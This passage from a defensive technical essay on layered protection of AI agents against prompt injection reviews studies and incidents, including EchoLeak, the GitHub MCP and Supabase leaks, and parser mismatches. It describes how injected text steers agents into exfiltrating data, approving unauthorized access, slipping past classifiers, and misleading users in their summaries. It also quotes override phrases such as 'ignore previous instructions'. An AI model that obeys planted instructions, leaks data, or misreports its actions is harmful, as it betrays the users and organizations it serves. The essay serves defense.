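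These are case studies, and Ji and colleagues did not measure how often such leaks occur. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 7.2% on Agent Security Bench, but those rates include attacks that succeeded for other reasons. The researchers also disabled the parts of each defense that need manual configuration, so a company's own payment rules might have stopped some of these attacks. They recommend blocking every channel that could bring untrusted information to the planner, including error messages, and then checking that the finished software blocks them.

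*The Framing Gap* (2026) found that isolation can be effective. It tested whether an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B could be made to leak a secret. When the planner never saw the web page and the model that read the page never held the secret, the only leak in 100 attempts came from a slip by the planner. The leak rate was 38.8% for one family of attacks when the page had its own input role but the planner was not isolated.

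When several agents work together, one agent's output can become another planner's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that untrusted data can't enter those instructions, but the data can still determine which branch of an existing plan runs. If the invoice plan is to pay small bills and query large ones, an email that misstates the amount could move a bill from one branch to the other, but it couldn't add a new branch.

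### The same model as agent and reviewer

Companies often use one model as both the agent and its reviewer because this is cheaper and simpler. The two layers then lack the separate decision logic they need, so wording that overcomes the agent's resistance to injection may also mislead the reviewer.

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) tested nine models in 3,479 runs, using the same model within each run to plan, carry out and review the work. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, planted text changed the plans by 45% to 77% on average, measured by how many steps differed. The reviewer still judged at least 95% of the attacked plans to be in line with the user's goal, but two judges based on other models found that the plans had moved away from it.

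The study's attack success rates count the plans that the reviewer flagged, so GPT-5's rate of 68%, the highest, describes attacks that its reviewer detected. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of a lenient reviewer, because Wang didn't pair each planner with reviewers based on other models.

Wang proposes comparing the plan with one from a different model. This check and a second check, which compares each step with the user's goal, outperformed same-model checks in 15 of 16 comparisons.

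Using a different model for the reviewer may not be enough if it still reads the attacker's text. Ji and colleagues planted text aimed at both the agent and the models checking it. The attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON, and from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield, which uses extra models to judge whether each call serves the user's task. Ordinary code that checks the supplier list doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't interpret the email.

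### When the attacker has the signing key

An API that accepts any correctly signed token has no check of its own. If an attacker obtains the signing key, the identity layer and the target-API layer fail together.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents. A supervisor assigns the work, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records. Of the 60 test tasks, 36 are safe and 24 are unsafe.

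The executor can apply two checks. One verifies a signed token that covers a single task and works only once. The other independently checks whether policy permits the action. For the attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. The routine held the signing secret, so it could produce valid tokens.

They ran all 60 tasks under each of four conditions. They describe the two single-check results only by comparison with the other two.

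| Checks before execution | Unsafe actions executed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Signed token only | Same as with neither check |
| Policy check only | Same as with both checks |
| Both | 0% |

The policy check provided all the containment. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The token result follows almost directly from the setup, because anyone with the secret can produce a signature that passes. Tokens can still stop attackers who don't have the secret and prevent the reuse of old approvals, but the experiment didn't test either benefit.

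The ablation used one random seed, one model and one set of tasks. The policy check also appears to have copied the labels used to score the tasks, so its perfect result shows that the executor enforced a correct policy, not that the policy could detect unsafe actions. Safin and colleagues therefore retested the two checks together, using a handwritten list of permitted actions and three seeds, and again no unsafe action went through, although the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

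For the accounts-payable agent, the authorization server should keep its signing key where neither the agent's runtime nor the payment API can read it. Safin and colleagues signed tokens with HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and verify them, so anyone who steals the secret from either the issuer or the verifier can forge tokens. Public-key signatures avoid this because the API needs only the public key. The API must still check the payee against the supplier list.

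### Agents that approve access for their users

User approval is a separate check only if the agent can't give that approval itself. Browser agents often work in a session where the user is signed in. The identity layer and the approval step then fail together, because the website can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in two scenarios. In one, a third party requested access to the user's account. In the other, the agent could register an outside address to receive the account's billing data. The user's task did not authorize granting access or registering the address, but text planted on a page presented the action as part of the work.

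Without a defense, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs. When harmless text replaced the planted text, they attempted it in none of 92 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize an approval, but it still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction had seemed much more effective on pages that labeled the planted text as untrusted, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded.

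The proposed repair puts the check in the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorizes, such as a named application's access to a named account, and it rejects every other request. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents still sent the unauthorized request and the service refused it. The agent completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task named it.

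Hossen ran the service on a local server and supplied the list directly. The software that derived the list from the task recognized only two forms of request. The results therefore show that the check works when the list is right, but not how a real service would obtain the list or recognize that an agent is using the session.

The planted text also reached the user. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused an access request, the agent's final summary listed approving the request as a next step. A user who followed this advice would approve the request that the service had just refused. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user. The accounts-payable system has the same weakness if the employee approves payments based on the agent's description instead of the payment service's record.

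### One call, two readings

The layers need to share a parser, which makes parsing an exception among the conditions. Models usually write a call's arguments in JSON, and each program that handles the call parses them separately. JSON leaves some details open, such as how to treat a repeated field, so the program that approves the call (the guard) may read one payee while the program that runs it (the executor) reads another. All the earlier checks on the payee then fail together, because they checked a different payee from the one the executor uses.

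Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave identical inputs to 17 configurations of parsers and validators. Of 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 parsed at least one input differently. The researchers also examined 4,693 tool definitions from public servers. Without any attack, 558 of these led to different arguments or verdicts in different components.

In three demonstrations, the guard approved one call and the executor ran another. In one of them, the executed call canceled a different customer's airline reservation. The same fault defeated the audit log, which recorded how the guard interpreted each call and so showed only the approved one. Someone investigating afterward would have found nothing wrong.

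In these demonstrations, the attacker had to control a component that handles the call on its way to the guard. Planted content alone was a weaker attack, since none of the ten models tested reproduced the ambiguous text in the structure of the call itself. But when a tool took a block of JSON as an argument, the models often copied such text into that argument. In one test, the researchers replayed 84 of these calls through a mismatched guard and executor, and the attacker's value got through in 82.

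They then compared repairs using 7,412 crafted inputs.

| Repair | Inputs that ran the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation of the arguments | 352 |
| Guard parses the call but forwards the original text | 361 |
| One shared parse | 0 |

With a shared parse, the software parses the call once, keeps only the fields in the approved tool definition, and gives the result to both the guard and the executor. If the result crosses a network, a cryptographic seal protects it. This repair blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls. But it parses JSON inside an argument only if someone has marked that argument in the tool definition, and the researchers found no definitions marked this way.

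A bug in a shared parser would still affect both the guard and the executor, but the guard would at least check the same call that the executor runs.

### Shared authors and administrators

If one person or model writes both the taint rules and the payment rules, a single misunderstanding can leave the same gap in the injection and target-API layers. Using different authors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Knight and Leveson's students made matching mistakes even though they worked separately.

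In an example from Ji and colleagues, a language model wrote Progent's rules for a request to pay a bill from a file. The rules restricted which file the agent could read but not who could receive the money, so an attacker could choose the recipient by planting text in the bill. Rules written by a model let through 2.7% of attacks on AgentDojo and 6.3% on Agent Security Bench, while handwritten rules let through none. However, the people who wrote rules by hand knew the tests in detail, and a company won't know future attacks that well. If a company used the same model to write both its Progent rules and its taint rules, the model might fail to restrict the recipient in either set.

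To divide the administrator's powers, as suggested earlier, the company needs separate accounts for the taint labels, the token settings and the supplier list. It also has to apply the same separation to account recovery and software updates. If one account can reset the other administrators' passwords, or install new code in all three layers, anyone who controls that account can still defeat all three.

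### Relaxing a layer because another exists

Independent layers can become dependent when someone decides that two checks are redundant. For example, Aljumaily and colleagues used taint labels to determine whether a person reviewed dangerous calls.

The company could make the same mistake with its supplier list. Suppose it changes the payment API to accept any payee that the taint tracker labels as trusted, because looking up each account seems unnecessary. With the miss rates assumed earlier, an attack gets past both layers 0.5% of the time if they fail independently ($0.1 \times 0.05$). After the change, the API misses every attack that the tracker has mislabeled, so the rate rises to 10%, even though the company's diagram still shows both layers.

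Adding a layer can also change how well a later one works, even if nobody relaxes a rule. In another experiment, Safin and colleagues planted forged approvals in documents that the researcher agent retrieved, which led the validator to reject 49.1% of the safe tasks. Adding a filter that removed the forged approvals cut false rejections to 7.4%. But the validator also began to approve 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, apparently because the forged approvals had been an obvious warning sign. The token and policy checks still stopped those actions. An error rate measured for the validator before the filter was added would no longer be accurate.

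Most of this dependence can be avoided by letting a layer refuse a call because of another layer's warning, but never letting it skip its own check because of another layer's approval. For example, the API can refuse a payment because the payee carries an untrusted label, but it should still check the supplier list when the label is trusted.

### Checking the invoice system

The company can verify some conditions by inspecting its access settings, code and designs. Others need tests, because a diagram can't show whether two models misread the same email or whether an error message carries text into the planner. To find leaks, testers can put a harmless, unique phrase in an email and search for it in everything the planner receives. To check whether one layer relies on another's verdict, they can force the first layer to approve every call and see whether the next still refuses the planted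 payment.

| Condition | What the invoice system needs | What fails together otherwise | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | Payment rules come from the employee's own words and company records, and no email text reaches the planner | Injection and target-API layers | Inspect the intended inputs; test for leaks |
| Separate decision logic | The agent's model doesn't review its own calls, and ordinary code checks the payee | The model's resistance and its reviewer | Inspect which models the company uses; test whether they miss the same attacks |
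| Separate keys | The agent can't sign tokens or give the employee's approval | Identity layer, approval step and any API that relies on them | Inspect who holds each key and session |
| Separate policy authors | Different people write and review the taint and payment rules | Injection and target-API layers | Inspect authorship; test for shared gaps |
| One reading of each call | The software checks, logs and pays from the same parsed call | All checks on the arguments, and the audit log | Inspect the route of the call; test with ambiguous inputs |
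| Separate administrators | No account can change the labels, token settings and supplier list | All three layers | Inspect permissions, recovery and update rights |
| No trust in another layer's verdict | The API checks the payee even after the other layers approve | The approving layer and the one that relies on it | Inspect the code for skipped checks; test by forcing an approval |

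## What incidents and deployed systems show

A company can run these checks on its own invoice system, but outsiders usually learn how a deployed defense works only when a researcher gets past it and publishes the method. Three cases from 2025 are published in enough detail to examine layer by layer. All three are demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

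Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's input. Aim Labs, a security research group, found a way to make Copilot send that material to an outside server. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker only had to send one email, which covered several topics that employees were likely to ask about so that Copilot would retrieve it alongside the company's own documents. It included instructions for the reader to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link.

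Copilot was using the employee's own access to company data. Only employees could use Copilot, and that restriction never failed, but it had no bearing on an attacker who never logged in. The attack got past five other controls:

1. A classifier checked the email for injected instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
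2. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
3. Copilot also removed external images, which a browser fetches without waiting for a click. The same alternative format worked again.
4. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved addresses. A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.
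5. Copilot normally cited the documents it had used. The email told the recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the same route through the first four.

The five failures amount to three separate faults, in the classifier, the filter and the approved list, so they are weaker evidence against defense in depth than five independent failures would be. The link and image filters shared one gap, which let through text that the chat window then displayed as an image. This resembles the mismatch between a guard and an executor that parse the same call differently. The citation depended on the model, which the attacker was already steering. The filter and the approved list were deterministic controls that consistently applied incomplete rules.

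Ravia's report also points to a missing control when it describes an "LLM scope violation," in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. A taint rule could have barred external addresses from any answer that an outsider's email had influenced, whatever the email's wording. But the software applying the rule would still have had to recognize the address, so the gap in the filter might have defeated the taint rule too.

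According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finalized a patch in May. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and users needed to do nothing, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia doesn't explain which gaps the patch closed, and the vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, only classifies the flaw broadly as injection. Microsoft may have fixed a single filter or added a new layer, which would have very different implications for the next attack.

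Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory for a later Copilot flaw, is similarly brief. Its description mentions a command injection that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network, but doesn't identify the controls that the attack got past. Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and that customers need to take no action.

### A public issue and private repositories

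GitHub publishes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that connects agents to its code-hosting service. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a user with both public and private repositories, using repositories created for the demonstration. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

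The server had no bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see the private data because it worked on the user's account. GitHub's access rules allowed every call because the user may read her own repositories and propose changes to them. The identity layer can't detect this kind of misuse within the token's scope. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak, but it would also have kept the agent from helping with private projects.

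Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users select "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gives no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion. If they are right, many users have turned off the one check that might have caught the leak.

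GitHub couldn't repair this on its server, according to Invariant Labs, so the proposed fix belongs in the agent's software. It allows only one repository per session. If an agent has called a tool on repository $r_1$ and proposes a call on $r_2$, the rule requires

$$r_1 = r_2$$

The comparison is deterministic and, unlike a gate such as ScopeGate, looks at a sequence of calls. It would have blocked the first read of a private repository, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories. It covers only the tools on its list, and an injected issue could still make the agent do damage inside the public repository. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule and did not publish a test of how many ordinary tasks the rule blocks.

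### A support ticket with access to the database

Supabase hosts databases for application developers. One of its main protections is row-level security, database rules that determine which records each user may see. In July 2025, the security company General Analysis described how an attacker could get around these rules with a support ticket. Willison (2025) summarizes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list recent support tickets. One of them, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the assistant to read a table of secret access tokens and post its contents as a reply. The attacker then reads the reply as an ordinary customer.

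Cursor was connected through a database role that bypasses row-level security, as Willison's summary notes. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that its MCP server does not bypass these rules, which "remain fully enforced", but concedes that the server was running with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the rules were working for customers but didn't apply to the agent. The attack therefore didn't test the rules.

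Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from posting the reply. Willison credits Supabase for this but asks for much clearer warnings. Read-only mode is a partial defense, because the assistant can still read the secrets and might be able to send them out through another tool.

Supabase had also put warnings around query results not to obey commands inside them, and experimented with classifiers. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which should be easier to fool, and concluded that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It now mainly recommends keeping agents away from production data altogether. It suggests CaMeL for companies that run the whole system themselves. It also announced plans to narrow agents' authority with tokens that carry permissions for particular tools and data.

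A check on each call is hard to write for this server because one of its tools runs raw SQL and takes an entire database command as its argument. `pay_invoice`, by contrast, has a payee and an amount that code can compare with records. Supabase still enabled the SQL tool by default in the July 2026 version of the server. A developer could write a rule that analyzes each command, or replace the tool with narrower ones such as "list tickets".

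### Which layers failed

The table separates controls that failed from those that were absent, switched off or meant for something else.

| | EchoLeak | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | An outsider's email | An issue on a public repository | A customer's support ticket |
| Agent's authority | The employee's mail, files and chats | The user's account, including private repositories | A database role exempt from row-level security |
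| Injection layer | Classifier failed; no taint rule reported | Model's training failed; no taint rule reported | Warnings reduced the risk; no taint rule reported |
| Identity layer | Worked, but not meant to stop this | Worked, but with a broader token than the task needed | Role much broader than the task needed |
| Checks on the action | Link and image filter failed; approved list contained a relay | Access rules allowed the calls as intended; user approval possibly switched off | Row-level security didn't apply; read-only mode not in use |
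| Change afterwards | Microsoft's patch, with its contents unclear | No server patch; one repository per session proposed | Advice to avoid production data; narrower tokens planned |

Of the three incidents, only EchoLeak shows an attack getting past several active controls meant to stop it. It proves this can happen in a major commercial product, but one case can't show how often. The other two are better evidence of missing layers than of layers failing together. In both, the agent had far more authority than the request required, and the attack would probably have failed if the company or user had chosen a narrower setting that already existed.

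None of the three systems used taint, identity and API controls together, so we can't tell from these cases whether an attacker could routinely defeat all three controls.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a layered defense for nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. The agents run on OpenClaw, the software that Zhao and colleagues tested. The paper's abstract describes four layers as deployed, but its history of the machines calls the complete architecture the "current migration target".

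| Layer | Design | Latest machine image, 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system | Multi-user setup, but no sandbox |
| Credentials | A separate proxy holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests | Keys in files with restricted permissions |
| Network | Each agent can contact only listed destinations | Filtering of domain-name lookups |
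| Prompt integrity | Trusted sender details, labels on untrusted content and five rules in the agent's instructions | The five rules |

Maiti reports only one part of the design as present on all nine agents, the set of five rules that tell the model, for instance, not to treat quoted text as a command. Maiti considers prompt integrity the most brittle of the four layers because it depends on the model following instructions. The paper mentions testing in which labels on untrusted content made the model less likely to obey injected instructions, but gives no attack success rates.

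An audit of nine machines at one company on 11 March 2026 found 12 credentials in a startup file on one agent's machine, including a GitHub token and keys for the company's model provider. On two machines, any program could read the file that stored all the agent's credentials. The company fixed the four high-severity problems that day, but several medium-severity ones remained open. Six of the machines had no finding above low severity.

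These faults were found without an attack on the fleet. An attacker who hijacked an agent could have read the keys and used them elsewhere, bypassing every check in the agent's software. The credential proxy should prevent this by keeping the keys out of the agent's reach. An attacker who controls the agent could still send requests through the proxy, but only within its limits on destination, rate and size.

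EchoLeak suggests that the planned network rules may be too loose. They let research agents contact GitHub, and operations agents contact Slack and Telegram, where attackers can also have accounts. Unless another check examines which repository or chat will receive the data, an agent could send patient records to an attacker through an approved destination.

Maiti compares the design with eleven case studies from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study of OpenClaw agents by Shapira and colleagues, and claims that it directly mitigates nine. The paper's table supports at most eight. Of the other three, one depends on the model provider, one is helpful behavior that needs no defense, and Maiti calls the third only partly covered. Maiti also infers the mitigations from the design and doesn't report repeating the attacks against the new layers. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated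 events cover 36 days.

The auditor is itself an AI agent with administrative access to all nine machines, which Maiti acknowledges makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company keeps the audit logs where this agent can't alter them, which would help investigators but wouldn't stop an attacker from using its access. Compromising this one agent could make several defenses fail together, a risk that separate administrators are supposed to remove.

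### Planted instructions on the public web

Demonstrations don't show how often people attempt these attacks. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Its teams searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

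Malicious prompt injections planted on web pages increased 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google. This category includes attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google counted the planted text, not attacks on particular agents or cases where an agent obeyed. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the monthly archives.

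Most of the prompt injections Google describes were fairly crude. Website owners used them to play pranks on AI assistants, promote their businesses or try to keep automated readers away. The attempts to steal data were few and simple, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the best absolute figures in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

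The researchers then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the planted text was for. Some texts had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
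| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of these texts tried to steal data. Much of the rest came from site owners defending their content against AI systems. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed about 81% of the injections on their own pages, and just 220 came from user contributions such as comments. Those 220 most resemble the GitHub and Supabase cases, where a stranger adds text that someone else's agent will read.

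Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text worked by giving 13 models 100 of the injections in four page formats and asking for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received the HTML. Converting a page to plain text removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers, so a company that does this before its agent reads the page may be discarding useful evidence. The 1.1% rate is less reassuring than it looks because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly from pages too long for the model.

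The models in this test had no tools, so 1.6% isn't a rate of executed attacks. Most of the text also wasn't written to defeat a particular agent, so an attacker who adapts to the company's defenses could do much better, as experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed.

Repeated wording in injected prompts could mean that attackers share tools, or that site owners copy one another's anti-bot text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, but many were defensive or produced nonsense. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

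All these counts probably miss the attacks that matter most to a company. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, support tickets or pages behind a login. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a harmless page. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to an employee.

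### Why the public record can't give a failure rate

Published cases overrepresent successful attacks because companies have little reason to announce that they blocked an injected payment, while researchers have good reason to publish when they get past a famous product. A single report could come from a system that stops 99 of 100 attacks or from one that stops all but one of a million. Vendors' test rates, such as those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, include failed attempts, but they don't show how often the surrounding layers fail together.

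The people who publish demonstrations of attacks often sell defenses against them. Aim and Invariant Labs both promote their own guardrails in their reports. This may influence which systems researchers test and which fixes they recommend, but it doesn't cast doubt on attacks that the affected vendor has confirmed.

The lack of known victims is also weak evidence of safety. In all three cases, the agent used valid access, so its actions could look normal in a log. The EchoLeak attack also kept its email out of Copilot's citations. Supabase's statement that there has been "no reported incident" is accurate, but a customer might never notice that an agent had copied a table.

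As in Han's experiment, even a company that published its blocked attacks might not know whether its later layers would have stopped the attacks that an earlier one blocked. Suppose it records 1,000 attempts. The injection layer stops 900, and the API check stops 95 of the remaining 100, so the API check misses 5% of the attacks it receives. If it would also have missed 45 of the other 900, its overall miss rate is 5% too, and the two layers fail independently. If it would have stopped all 900, its overall miss rate is only 0.5%, and its failures are concentrated among the attacks that the injection layer also missed.

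To tell these cases apart, the company could block the refused calls but still record what each later layer would have decided. The records would still omit emails that a classifier removed before the model read them, and any successful attack that nobody noticed.
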